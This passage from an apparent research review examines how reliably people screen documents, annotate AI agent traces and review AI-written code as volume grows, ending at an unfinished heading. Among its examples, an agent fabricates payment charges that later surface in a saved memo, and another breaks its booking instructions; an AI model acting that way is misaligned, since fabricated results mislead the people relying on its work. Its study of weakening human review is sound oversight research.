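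In one of the evaluations, the studies missed by single screening did not change the medical review's conclusions, but in another, they changed the conclusions substantially in three of six cases. Single screening is attractive because it takes about 60% less time, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (2022).

The difficulty of the screening criteria may affect accuracy as much as the number of people applying them. Cochrane Crowd volunteers wrongly rejected only 4 of 109 relevant studies in a set of urgent COVID-19 reviews, according to *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2026), volunteers on the same site missed 14 of 123 relevant studies. The researchers attribute the misses to complicated rules about which participants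 a study could include and to a training module with only five practice records.

### Volume, fatigue and long documents

Fatigue may have contributed to the poor results in law. The original Verizon review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and Roitblat and colleagues think the long hours "almost certainly" made the lawyers tired and inattentive, but they did not compare verdicts from the start and end of a shift. The volunteers in the medical trial screened only 100 abstracts each, so their results are weak evidence of how someone would perform on their ten-thousandth. In the evaluations of single screening, reviewers faced between 373 and 12,477 records, but the topics and criteria also varied, so the evaluations don't isolate the effect of the number of records.

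Practice may also offset fatigue. All of Wang's students felt that judging became easier as they read more documents on a topic. An experiment could separate the two effects by placing the same relevant documents early in the queue for some reviewers and late for others, as Fregnan and colleagues did with code files.

Large collections can also cause misses because relevant items are usually rare in them. Grossman and Cormack cite experiments in which people searching images missed more targets when targets were uncommon. The TREC reviewers read samples with a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, so their recall on the whole collection might have been even lower. A person checking AI outputs could likewise miss more faults when there are hundreds of sound outputs for each faulty one.

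These results apply less well to a single long document. A lawyer can accept a fifty-page file after finding one relevant paragraph, but someone checking a fifty-page report for errors has to read all of it. Wang comes closest to measuring the effect of document length. Forty-two of the 400 documents took at least one student more than ten minutes, and most of these were much longer than the others. With these long documents, the students skimmed the abstract and conclusion or used an index, and worried that they had missed something important. Wang did not report whether the students were less accurate on them.

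## Annotating long AI outputs and agent trajectories

People who annotate AI outputs (label or rate them for training and testing) seem to skim long material much as Wang's students did. A 2025 study of reading behavior found that annotators skip the later parts of responses. It found no link between this skipping and their disagreements, so uneven reading does not seem to be why annotators differ. Skipping can still do harm, because two annotators who both stop early will miss the same later errors and so won't disagree about them.

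In 2020, researchers found that annotators agreed less about translation errors as sentences got longer. Longer sentences usually have more complicated grammar, so length may not be the whole cause.

A 2026 study found that agreement among experts dropped from 93% to 60% on texts over which language models disagreed. A developer could therefore pick out hard texts, without knowing what makes them hard, by having several models judge every text and sending those on which they disagree to additional reviewers. This would miss texts on which all the models make the same mistake.

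### What a trajectory contains

An agent trajectory, or trace, is the ordered record of an AI agent's reasoning, its actions and the responses it received while working on a task. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 49-step trajectory from a test of airline customer service. A customer asks the agent to change two flights and to consider upgrading to business class within a budget of $200. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so the customer asks about upgrading only the outbound one. At step 25 the agent offers to do this, although its instructions require all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The booking system then charges for business class on both flights, and the payment fails. The agent keeps trying to pay until step 45, when it transfers the customer to a person.

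The payment problem at the end of this record was caused by a delocalized error, a conflict between step 25 and the instructions. Someone who reads only the end would see the problem but miss its cause. The record also contains errors that did little or no harm. At step 9 the agent ignored the customer's preferred flight times but still found a suitable flight. From step 13 on, it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations.

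An annotator could have to answer any of these questions about the record:

- Did the agent succeed? It did not, and the state of the booking shows this.
- Does the record contain an error? It contains several.
- Which step contains the first error? Step 9 does.
- Which error was decisive? The one at step 25 was, because the agent could still have completed the task if it had acted correctly there.

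Annotators answer the last question by imagining what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, without rerunning the task.

Finding the decisive error is difficult partly because failed runs contain so many others. In a pilot by Qi and colleagues, three computer science undergraduates reviewed 50 failed runs totaling 1,373 steps. All three marked the same 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that were not decisive. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step contained an error and 0.38 on what became of the error afterward. Longer runs had more errors, which gave annotators more candidates for the decisive one.

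Knowing which step went wrong is useful, at least to an agent that has to repair the damage. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, had AI agents resume their own failed runs from the decisive error or up to 25 steps after it. The three strongest agents completed 18% of these runs without help, 24% when told only that an earlier error existed, and 37% when told the step, the application and the type of error.

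### The time it takes to annotate a trace

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and log debugging annotated 148 traces of web research and bug fixing. They went through each call to a model or a tool in order and recorded the location, type, evidence and severity of every error they found. They found 841 errors, almost six per trace.

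A web research trace took about 30 minutes to annotate and a bug-fixing trace about 40. Machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes, respectively. Nobody looked up facts outside the traces, which would have added more time.

Even two hours is short for this much material. The raw files averaged about 290,000 tokens for web research and 620,000 for bug fixing, where a token is a word or part of one. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need roughly 15 hours to read a web research file and 32 to read a bug-fixing file. Much of the text is presumably formatting and repetition that annotators can safely skip, but they have to work out which parts those are.

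Deshpande and colleagues assessed agreement between annotators by how often reviewers changed labels in a set of 63 traces. The reviewers changed labels on 5.6% of the recorded calls in the bug-fixing traces and 5.3% in the web research traces, or about 62 of 1,141 calls in total. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement.

The share of labels that reviewers changed does not measure independent agreement, because the reviewers started from labels that someone else had already made. A reviewer who approved every label without reading the trace would have changed 0% of them and appeared to agree perfectly. Reviewers can also easily miss errors that the annotator missed, since no label marks them.

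The 5% looks small partly because most calls contain no error. In the full dataset, 29% of calls have at least one error. If the 63 traces were similar, they had about 330 such calls, and the 62 changes equal almost a fifth of that number. A test of independent agreement would give the second annotator an unlabeled trace, and agreement could then be much lower than 95%.

### Agreement on answers, errors and steps

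A physics study shows how much agreement depends on the question. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three AI models wrote to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be hard for the best models. Each solution was a series of numbered steps. The solutions were shorter than most agent trajectories, and those with errors had a median of 10 to 12.5 steps.

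In a pilot before the main study, six annotators independently judged 18 solutions to six other questions. In the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, one AI model labeled all 237 and revised its labels after another model criticized them. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed in the pilot and how often the physicists agreed with the AI labels in the main study.

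| Question | Annotators in the pilot | Physicists and AI | Physicists and AI, approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% | 0.90 |
| Is there an error in the reasoning? | 85.9% | 79.3% | 0.58 |
| Which step has the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% | 0.43 |

The same people judged the same solutions throughout the pilot, so length, subject and expertise can't explain why agreement fell by half between the second question and the third. The pilot was small, with eighteen solutions to six problems, but agreement followed the same order in the main study.

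Some of the fall in agreement comes from chance, since two people who guess will match less often on one step out of ten than on a yes-or-no question. The last column roughly corrects for this. For the first two questions, it assumes that the physicists and the AI gave each verdict as often as it appears in the study's final labels. For the third, it uses the 15.1% rate of chance agreement that Yeadon and colleagues calculated for solutions where both sides named a step. After the correction, naming the step is still the least reliable judgment, but the larger drop is between judging the answer and judging whether the reasoning contains an error.

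Annotators who disagreed about the step often chose neighboring ones. In the pilot, agreement rose to 64.3% when answers one step apart counted as the same, and Yeadon and colleagues note that both steps were often defensible. The annotators argued most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and abandons it. The researchers adopted the rule that trying an unsuitable approach is not an error, but making a false statement along the way is.

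Yeadon and colleagues also asked annotators for the first false step rather than the most damaging one, because they expected judgments about which error mattered most to be less reliable. One example in their guidelines is a solution with a height misread as 2R instead of R at step 2 and the wrong distance used at step 7. Annotators had to name step 2, even though the error at step 7 determines the answer.

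Judging only the answer misses some faulty reasoning. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error. Most of these errors did not affect the answer, because the model corrected them, they concerned a side point, or the result did not depend on the exact number. In two cases the model reached the right answer by luck. In one, part of the question was whether a certain frequency goes up or down when a violinist puts a mute on the bridge. The model correctly said that it goes down, but it argued from the amplitude, which is a different quantity.

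### When the official answer is wrong

Annotators agree so well about final answers partly because they can check them against an answer key, but the key may be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and judged the official answers to 16 of them incorrect or unphysical. They used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions in the main study.

Some questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would have been marked wrong.

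An answer key can also affect judgments about the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI models to find the first false step in each solution, with and without the correct answer. With the answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong conclusions, but no more, and perhaps slightly fewer, of those that reached the right conclusion through a faulty step. They named the exact step in 38% of the faulty solutions with the answer, compared with 26% without it.

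The researchers then gave seven of the models a false key. When the key matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of solutions the models flagged as wrong was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had identified the faulty step without a key, it accepted the solution when given the false one. When the false key contradicted a sound solution, the models flagged the solution as wrong much more often, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

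Yeadon and colleagues did not repeat this test with people. People who trust the key might make similar mistakes, since they have reason to read a matching answer less carefully and to search a mismatched one until something seems wrong. The annotators who labeled the agent trajectories discussed below all had information about the outcome.

### Agreement on the decisive step

Three research groups have measured agreement on where a failed agent run went wrong. Qi and colleagues' dataset, TrajErrBench, covers runs from customer service and software development. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers runs from coding and terminal work. Hu and colleagues' OS-RecoveryEval covers tasks in which an agent operates several desktop applications.

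| Dataset | Average steps | Step that annotators looked for | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 | Earliest step where acting correctly could have saved the run | 0.91 |
| CodeTracer | 20 to 44, depending on the agent framework | Earliest decision in the chain that led to the failing test | 0.73 |
| OS-RecoveryEval | Over 60 | Earliest error that the agent never undid and that made the task unsolvable | 0.77 to 0.88 |
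| TrajErrBench, software | 120 | Same as for customer service | 0.67 |

Hu and colleagues report a range of kappas in their main text without saying which labels they belong to. Their annotators also recorded the type of error and when the agent noticed it, so the kappa for the step alone could be anywhere in that range.

These kappas are much higher than the physics results would suggest, especially for such long records. One reason is that every run had failed, so the annotators did not have to decide whether there was an error. In TrajErrBench they also saw which requirements the final booking had violated or which tests the code had failed. In CodeTracer they had a reference solution and could use the original computing environment. Someone supervising an agent usually has none of this, and has to notice that something is wrong before looking for the faulty step.

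Information about the outcome is especially useful when the damage appears late. In one run that Hu and colleagues describe, an agent skipped seven real payment profiles at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. Mistakes of perception or planning like this one typically took 17 steps to become visible, and 60% became visible only at the final step.

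### Cases that the agreement figures leave out

The kappa of 0.67 for software in TrajErrBench covers only the runs that Qi and colleagues kept. Three people annotated each of 110 runs. In 24, all three chose different steps, and the researchers dropped these runs before calculating agreement. This makes sense for a dataset that needs one right answer per run, but the kappa overstates how well people agree on runs of this sort because it leaves out the hardest cases.

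The published figures are enough to estimate the effect. Among the 86 runs that remained, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. In each of these runs, either all three annotators gave the same answer, so all three pairs agreed, or two did, so one pair in three agreed. An average of 66.7% therefore means that about 43 runs were unanimous and 43 had one dissenter. Including the other 24 runs lowers pairwise agreement to about 52% and the share of unanimous runs to 39%. Chance agreement is close to zero because there are so many steps to choose from, so kappa would also be a little over 0.5.

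Before the annotators answered, Qi and colleagues also showed them all the same reference material, which was three AI models' proposals for the decisive step in each run. No single model determined the results, since the final labels matched each model's proposal 53% to 77% of the time for customer service and 31% to 56% for software. The proposals could still have raised agreement among annotators, perhaps more for customer service, where they matched the final labels more often. The experiment had no group that worked without the proposals, so it could not measure this effect.

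In *CodeTracer*, two people independently annotated a random 15% of the runs, which is a better test than the revision of existing labels in *TRAIL*. But the annotators were the researchers themselves, and each had studied up to 15 attempts at the same task by different agents. They also had to label ambiguous steps, such as partly correct repairs, as incorrect. This rule makes the labels more consistent but doesn't make it clearer whether a step was wrong.

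### Length, domain or question

Annotators do not always agree less on longer records. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 91% of the time in customer service runs averaging 29 steps, but only 43% of the time in the physics pilot, where the solutions were probably less than half as long. The customer service annotators had suggestions to consider and were looking for an error that had caused a known failure, often by breaking an explicit rule. The physics annotators were looking for the first false statement, even a harmless one.

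Even when the records are simple, how well annotators agree depends on the question they are asked. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents grade-school arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. Two annotators, who could not see any existing labels, judged 40 randomly chosen traces. Both matched the software's verdict on the final answer every time, but their kappa on whether the agent had verified its work was only 0.29.

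In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without using the calculator again or mentioning the mistake. It is unclear from the trace whether the agent checked the result or already knew the answer and never relied on the calculator. Kappa also tends to be low when one verdict is rare, and an earlier review of traces from this experiment found verification in only 6 of 81.

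Annotators can agree more about where an error occurred than about how to classify it. In the customer service runs, kappa was 0.91 for the decisive step, 0.73 for the phase of work in which the error occurred, such as planning or reasoning, and 0.41 for what the error contradicted, such as the instructions or an earlier result. The order was the same for the software runs, at 0.67, 0.42 and 0.38. Annotators could often identify the same step but disagree about what was wrong with it, so a reviewer who finds the right step may still give the developer the wrong diagnosis.

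The evidence about domain is weaker. The two sets of coding runs have the lowest kappas, 0.73 and 0.67, even though one set has runs several times as long as the other. The OS-RecoveryEval runs are longer than those in CodeTracer, but their annotators agreed at least slightly more. Coding failures may be harder to diagnose because many different changes could have fixed them, or because diagnosing them takes more specialist knowledge. There are only four sets, each with its own annotators and rules, so the difference could have other causes.

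Length may still play a part. The longer of the two coding sets has the lower kappa, and so does the longer of the other two. AI models also get worse at naming the decisive step as runs get longer. The existing methods that Qi and colleagues tested were right on 35% to 50% of short runs and fewer than 15% of long ones. But the long runs mostly came from different tasks than the short ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length either.

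None of these studies varies length alone. In TrajErrBench, the software runs are four times as long as the customer service runs, but they also differ in subject, agents and the information about the failure. As with code changes, a researcher could isolate the effect of length by padding one failed run with routine steps that do not affect the outcome. Qi and colleagues could partly isolate it with their existing labels by comparing agreement on the shorter and longer software runs, provided they restored the 24 they removed.

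## Records of code review in working projects

A common rule for software teams is to keep a code change under 200 to 400 lines, because reviewers supposedly miss more in larger ones. The rule comes from a study that SmartBear, which sells a code review tool, finished in 2006 at the network equipment maker Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is SmartBear's own summary of the study.

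For ten months, 50 developers used SmartBear's tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product. The tool recorded the lines, hours and defects in 2,500 reviews. Reviewers reported far fewer defects per thousand lines in changes of more than 200 lines, and SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised against reading more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It combined these two rules to get a third, to stop after about an hour, and added that other research supports it.

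SmartBear measures a review's effectiveness by the number of defects found per thousand lines. This rate does not measure recall, the share of defects that reviewers found, because nobody knows how many defects the Cisco changes contained. Large changes often include moved, renamed or generated code, which may have few defects per line. A reviewer who found 60% of the defects in every change would still report fewer per line in changes with more of this code. Dividing by length also favors small changes. If reviewers reported two defects in every review, the rate would be 20 per thousand lines for a 100-line change and 2 for a 1,000-line change.

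In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, where the number of defects is known, the number found per line fell much more than recall, the share of defects found. Reviewers found about 57 defects per thousand lines in the small change and 6 in large change A, a fall of almost 90%, while recall fell by only about 40%, from 59% to 35%. Recall was also 35% in large change B, but reviewers found more than twice as many defects per line there as in change A. The Cisco figures may therefore reflect a real fall in recall, but they can't show how large it was or at what length it began.

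SmartBear interpreted low defect rates differently elsewhere in the study. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change before review, and reviewers found almost no defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less critical. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes. Low rates in large changes need the same kind of check, because they could also mean either better code or worse reviewing.

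The company also had a commercial interest in showing that reviews are effective when done with a tool like its own. Its rule may still be sensible, since the experiment supports the same general conclusion, but little evidence supports the exact numbers.

### Later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests

*Does Order Matter?* draws on a much larger set of records, 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects, each changing at least two files. Every additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%, and ten additional files would lower them by 60%. Some of this drop is dilution, since a reviewer who comments on three files in every review covers a smaller share of a larger pull request. A file without comments may also be one that the reviewer read and found no problems in.

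To estimate how many defects reviewers had missed, the researchers looked at the next pull request that changed the same file. If a commit in that pull request changed the file and its description included a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they counted the file as having had a hidden bug at the earlier review.

| | Share of files that the next pull request fixed |
|---|---|
| Position 1 in the list of files | 56.7% |
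| Position 30 | 61.5% |
| Pull requests with 2 or 3 files | Over 60% |
| Pull requests with 10 files | 35.1% |
| Pull requests with more than 20 files | Over 59% |

The measure may count bugs that the earlier reviewer couldn't have caught. Two experienced developers checked 384 commits and confirmed that the keywords usually identify bug fixes, but a fix may repair an older fault in another part of the file or respond to a new requirement. The percentages also leave out files that nobody changed again, which, judging by the published counts, were more than half of the total.

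The difference between early and late files is small, with position accounting for about 0.05% of the variation in whether a fix followed. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with that of size. The researchers did not adjust for how complex a file was or how often developers changed it, and files that come late in the alphabet may differ in both. Many reviewers don't follow the displayed order; in an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same group, 42% said they did. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment that moved a defect from the first file to the last, and that experiment is better evidence that position matters.

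The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. Other explanations are possible. Developers often repair code through a series of small changes, so a fix may be likely to follow a two-file change however good the review was. The dip at ten files also appears narrow. The published test statistic implies that pull requests of exactly ten files contain at most about 4% of the files studied, and a few projects that regularly make routine ten-file changes could have caused the dip. The researchers advise against treating ten files as a target.

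Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after adjustment for the size of the pull request. Reviewers probably comment most on code that looks risky, and nobody knows how many more fixes that code would have needed without their comments, so this result does not mean that the comments were useless.

### A company whose output outgrew review

AI-written code has put more pressure on reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of pull requests with AI. By April 2026, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from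 about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages can be combined with the growth in volume to show roughly how much reviewing people did:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

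The company kept up with the growth in output by merging more changes without human review. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Human review did not get faster. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from 63 hours before output grew.

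### Whether the code got worse

If weaker review had let many more defects through, developers should have had to undo or repair more changes. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly at the company. He and colleagues also checked how often the author of a change opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others, against a base rate of 45.5%.

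That is probably because authors were busier after AI-written changes, not because the code was worse. They also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often after those changes, which a defect in the earlier change would not normally cause. He and colleagues put the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, and their p-value implies a margin of error of about two points either way.

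This comparison covers changes by the same author in the same month, when human review had decreased for AI-written and other code alike. It suggests that AI-written changes did not need noticeably more quick repairs than others, but it can't show whether both kinds would have needed fewer under the old standard of review. The trend in undone changes is more direct evidence on that question, but developers often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it.

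Other figures from the company are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that AI, at the level of use reached in April 2026, increased bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, new features 2.1 times and pull requests overall 1.8 times. Some of the difference could come from wording, since the researchers classified pull requests mainly by title and AI tools write more uniform titles. The extra fixes might also have cleared old bugs that had never been worth a developer's time, or repaired new defects that reviewers had missed. The data can't separate these possibilities.

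The findings that He and colleagues cite on longer-term quality also conflict. One study found that open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor ended up with more complex code. In a controlled experiment, developers who later had to extend code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain.

The company's records are therefore evidence against a large, sudden rise in defects that surface within days. They provide little evidence about security holes, outages or code that slowly becomes harder to change. The changes the company labels as AI-written may also be safer than average, which would make AI code look better than it is.

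### How often people review AI-written changes

Whether AI-written code gets less human review in open-source projects depends on how researchers weight the repositories. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 repositories from organizations that develop AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each repository by active contributors instead of pull requests. A few repositories that merge many AI-written changes with little review could produce this pattern, even if most contributors work in projects that review both kinds equally often.

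Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also found that the share of pull requests without review depended on which repositories were included. In their full sample, 61% of AI-written pull requests had no review from a person or an AI tool. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

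| Share of pull requests with human review | AI-written | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues, October 2025, all pull requests pooled | 71% | 82% |
| The same month, weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% |
| Duma and colleagues, same repositories, any human review | 30% | 31% |
| The same repositories, human review without AI review | 6% | 17% |

People were involved about equally often in the AI-written and human-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues compared. But about 26% of human comments on the AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on the human-written changes. The remaining comments also include remarks such as "thanks", so a count of human reviews overstates how often someone evaluated the code.

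The trend over time is also uncertain. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of AI-written pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written baseline of 14% by early 2026. Developers may have become more careful after an initial period of trust, but the paper cites another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. In the paper's own data, 40% of AI-written changes were reviewed only by the developer who had told the agent to make them. AI-written changes received independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author.

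In data from Bodkin and colleagues, the gap in human review is clearest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which they call fleet operators. At the low point, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, compared with about 80% of ordinary changes without detected AI use. Some of these accounts probably belong to people who run many agents at once, but the definition uses only volume, and their review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were common. Their share of merged pull requests has since grown from 5% to 15%.

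Bodkin and colleagues also found that human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, for both AI-written and other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code. Reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over far more code. As with the Cisco rates, the fall could also mean that the added lines needed less comment, especially since the counts include generated files.

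### Knowledge from outside the change

A reviewer sometimes needs to know about code that the pull request doesn't show. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had updated instructions for evaluating data, and a reviewer pointed out that most people use a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. The true share is probably higher than 6.5%, because the automated search missed many references.

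Such comments were more common in larger projects. The odds rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, so a rate of 5% in one project would correspond to about 6.6% in a project with ten times as many files. Human-written pull requests showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between them and the AI-written ones. The need for outside knowledge thus seems to depend more on project size than on AI authorship. These figures count only the cases where a reviewer had the knowledge and used it, so they leave out cases where nobody noticed that an agent had ignored existing code.

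### What developers report

Surveys capture parts of the work that the records miss, such as a reviewer's sense of having rushed. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at the company where they interviewed the developers quoted earlier. Those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding compared their experiences then and now:

| Experience while reviewing | More often now | Less often now |
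|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across changes | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

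The answers suggest that review has become shallower but that some aspects of the submitted work have improved. Elsewhere in the survey, 78% of respondents thought that using AI had made their reviews better, and 4% thought worse. The survey does not measure recall, because reviewers can report only the subtle mistakes they noticed. Their confidence may also be a poor guide, since the programmers who judged AI-written assertions were about as confident when wrong as when right. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

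In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) described review effort as depending on more than whether AI wrote the code. They were willing to review AI-written changes that had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the author skipped. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was about the same for AI-written and human-written code.

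### Comprehension audits

Reviewers can approve work they barely understand, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work at an AI laboratory, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people then have to explain it at short notice, without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. For each important part, at least one of them must be able to answer the experts' questions. If nobody can, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until someone can.

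The auditors would check only a sample. If the responsible people did not understand a quarter of the projects, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of those projects. If they did not understand 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. These figures assume that the auditors recognize every failure of understanding.

In one invented example, a system tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. AI wrote most of the code, people reviewed every pull request, and all the automatic tests passed. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system excludes unfinished runs from the ranking. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague discovers that the system fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

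The audits would measure whether people know enough to recognize errors, which limits recall, but not how many errors they find. A team could therefore pass even if its work contains errors. In a second invented example, an engineer discards an odd test result and cannot justify it, but understands the system and admits the weakness. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. No laboratory has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot in which a failure would not restrict development.

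## Trials of splitting, ordering and checklists

When a team has more material than its reviewers can keep up with, one option is decomposition, which means dividing one long judgment into many short ones and combining the results. Suppose ten people each spend an hour on a different ten pages of a hundred-page document. By the reading formula, with k at 0.5, they will find 95% of the local errors they know enough to recognize, while one person who spends an hour on the whole document will find 26%.

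Most of that gain comes from the nine extra hours. One person who spent ten well-rested hours on the document would also find 95%. Splitting helps because nobody has to read for ten hours, and a lawyer can read the legal pages while an accountant reads the financial ones.

All of this depends on each error being visible within a single piece. The ten readers could each check their own piece perfectly and still miss the conflict between pages 4 and 71 of the contract.

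### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tried decomposition on entire novels in 2021. It trained a version of its language model GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. At each level, people judged the model's work against the text it had just summarized, so they could supervise it without reading the book. The final summaries matched the average quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

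An error at the bottom of such a tree passes upward. Suppose the summary of one section names the wrong sister as the heir to a house. A reviewer at the next level uses that summary as the source text, and will find that the new summary matches it. Omissions pass upward too. The model may leave out a letter that someone burns in chapter 2, because nothing in that chapter makes it seem important. When the letter turns out to matter in chapter 30, the higher levels have no record of it.

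If each level preserved a given fact 95% of the time, only 86% of facts would survive three levels, even though reviewers at every level would see work that was 95% right. A reviewer who already doubts a statement can still use the tree to trace it back to the original passage.

### Judging a summary clause by clause

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge a long summary more consistently when they judge it in small pieces. The 120 summaries, of science fiction stories and medical papers, averaged a little over 200 words. Three annotators rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source. Three annotators also judged every clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses became the summary's score. The table shows the average spread (standard deviation) between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

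| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, with models kept from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, but the clause scores gave more precise estimates of each system's quality from the same number of summaries.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, and some of the improvement comes from averaging, since an average of many yes-or-no verdicts varies little even if the verdicts are random. The story summaries probably had about two dozen clauses each. Annotators who tossed a coin for every clause would have had a spread of at most about 10 points, and annotators who approved a random 85% of clauses would have had a spread of at most about 7. A low spread therefore doesn't show that annotators approved the same clauses or that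 they approved the right ones.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether annotators could catch planted errors when judging summaries clause by clause. They changed a name or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses from human-written story summaries, and mixed the altered summaries with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.71. But no annotators rated whole summaries containing the same errors, so the test can't show that splitting helped them catch more errors.

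To save work, annotators could judge only some of the clauses. Scores based on a random half of the clauses had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. At 0.89, the two sets of scores would rank about 94% of pairs of summaries in the same order, ignoring ties. Some correlation is guaranteed because the full scores include the sampled half. The spread between annotators' scores was 30% to 40% larger when they judged only half the clauses.

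Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that judging half the clauses, like other spot checks, works less well when errors are rare. Three annotators, each judging a different random half, would all miss a single false clause one time in eight, even if they recognized every error they saw. The summaries in the study contained many errors.

Even with the summary split into clauses, an annotator may have to search a 5,000-word story to decide whether one clause is faithful, and most of the annotators the researchers questioned said they needed to read all of it. Highlighting the relevant source sentences made little difference, even when the researchers had picked them by hand. Accuracy was 92% with highlights and 93% without. The hand-picked highlights cut the time for each of the first five clauses from 116 seconds to 60, but the median over all clauses stayed at about 40 seconds, probably because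 annotators soon knew the story well enough to find the relevant passage themselves.

### Splitting a code change

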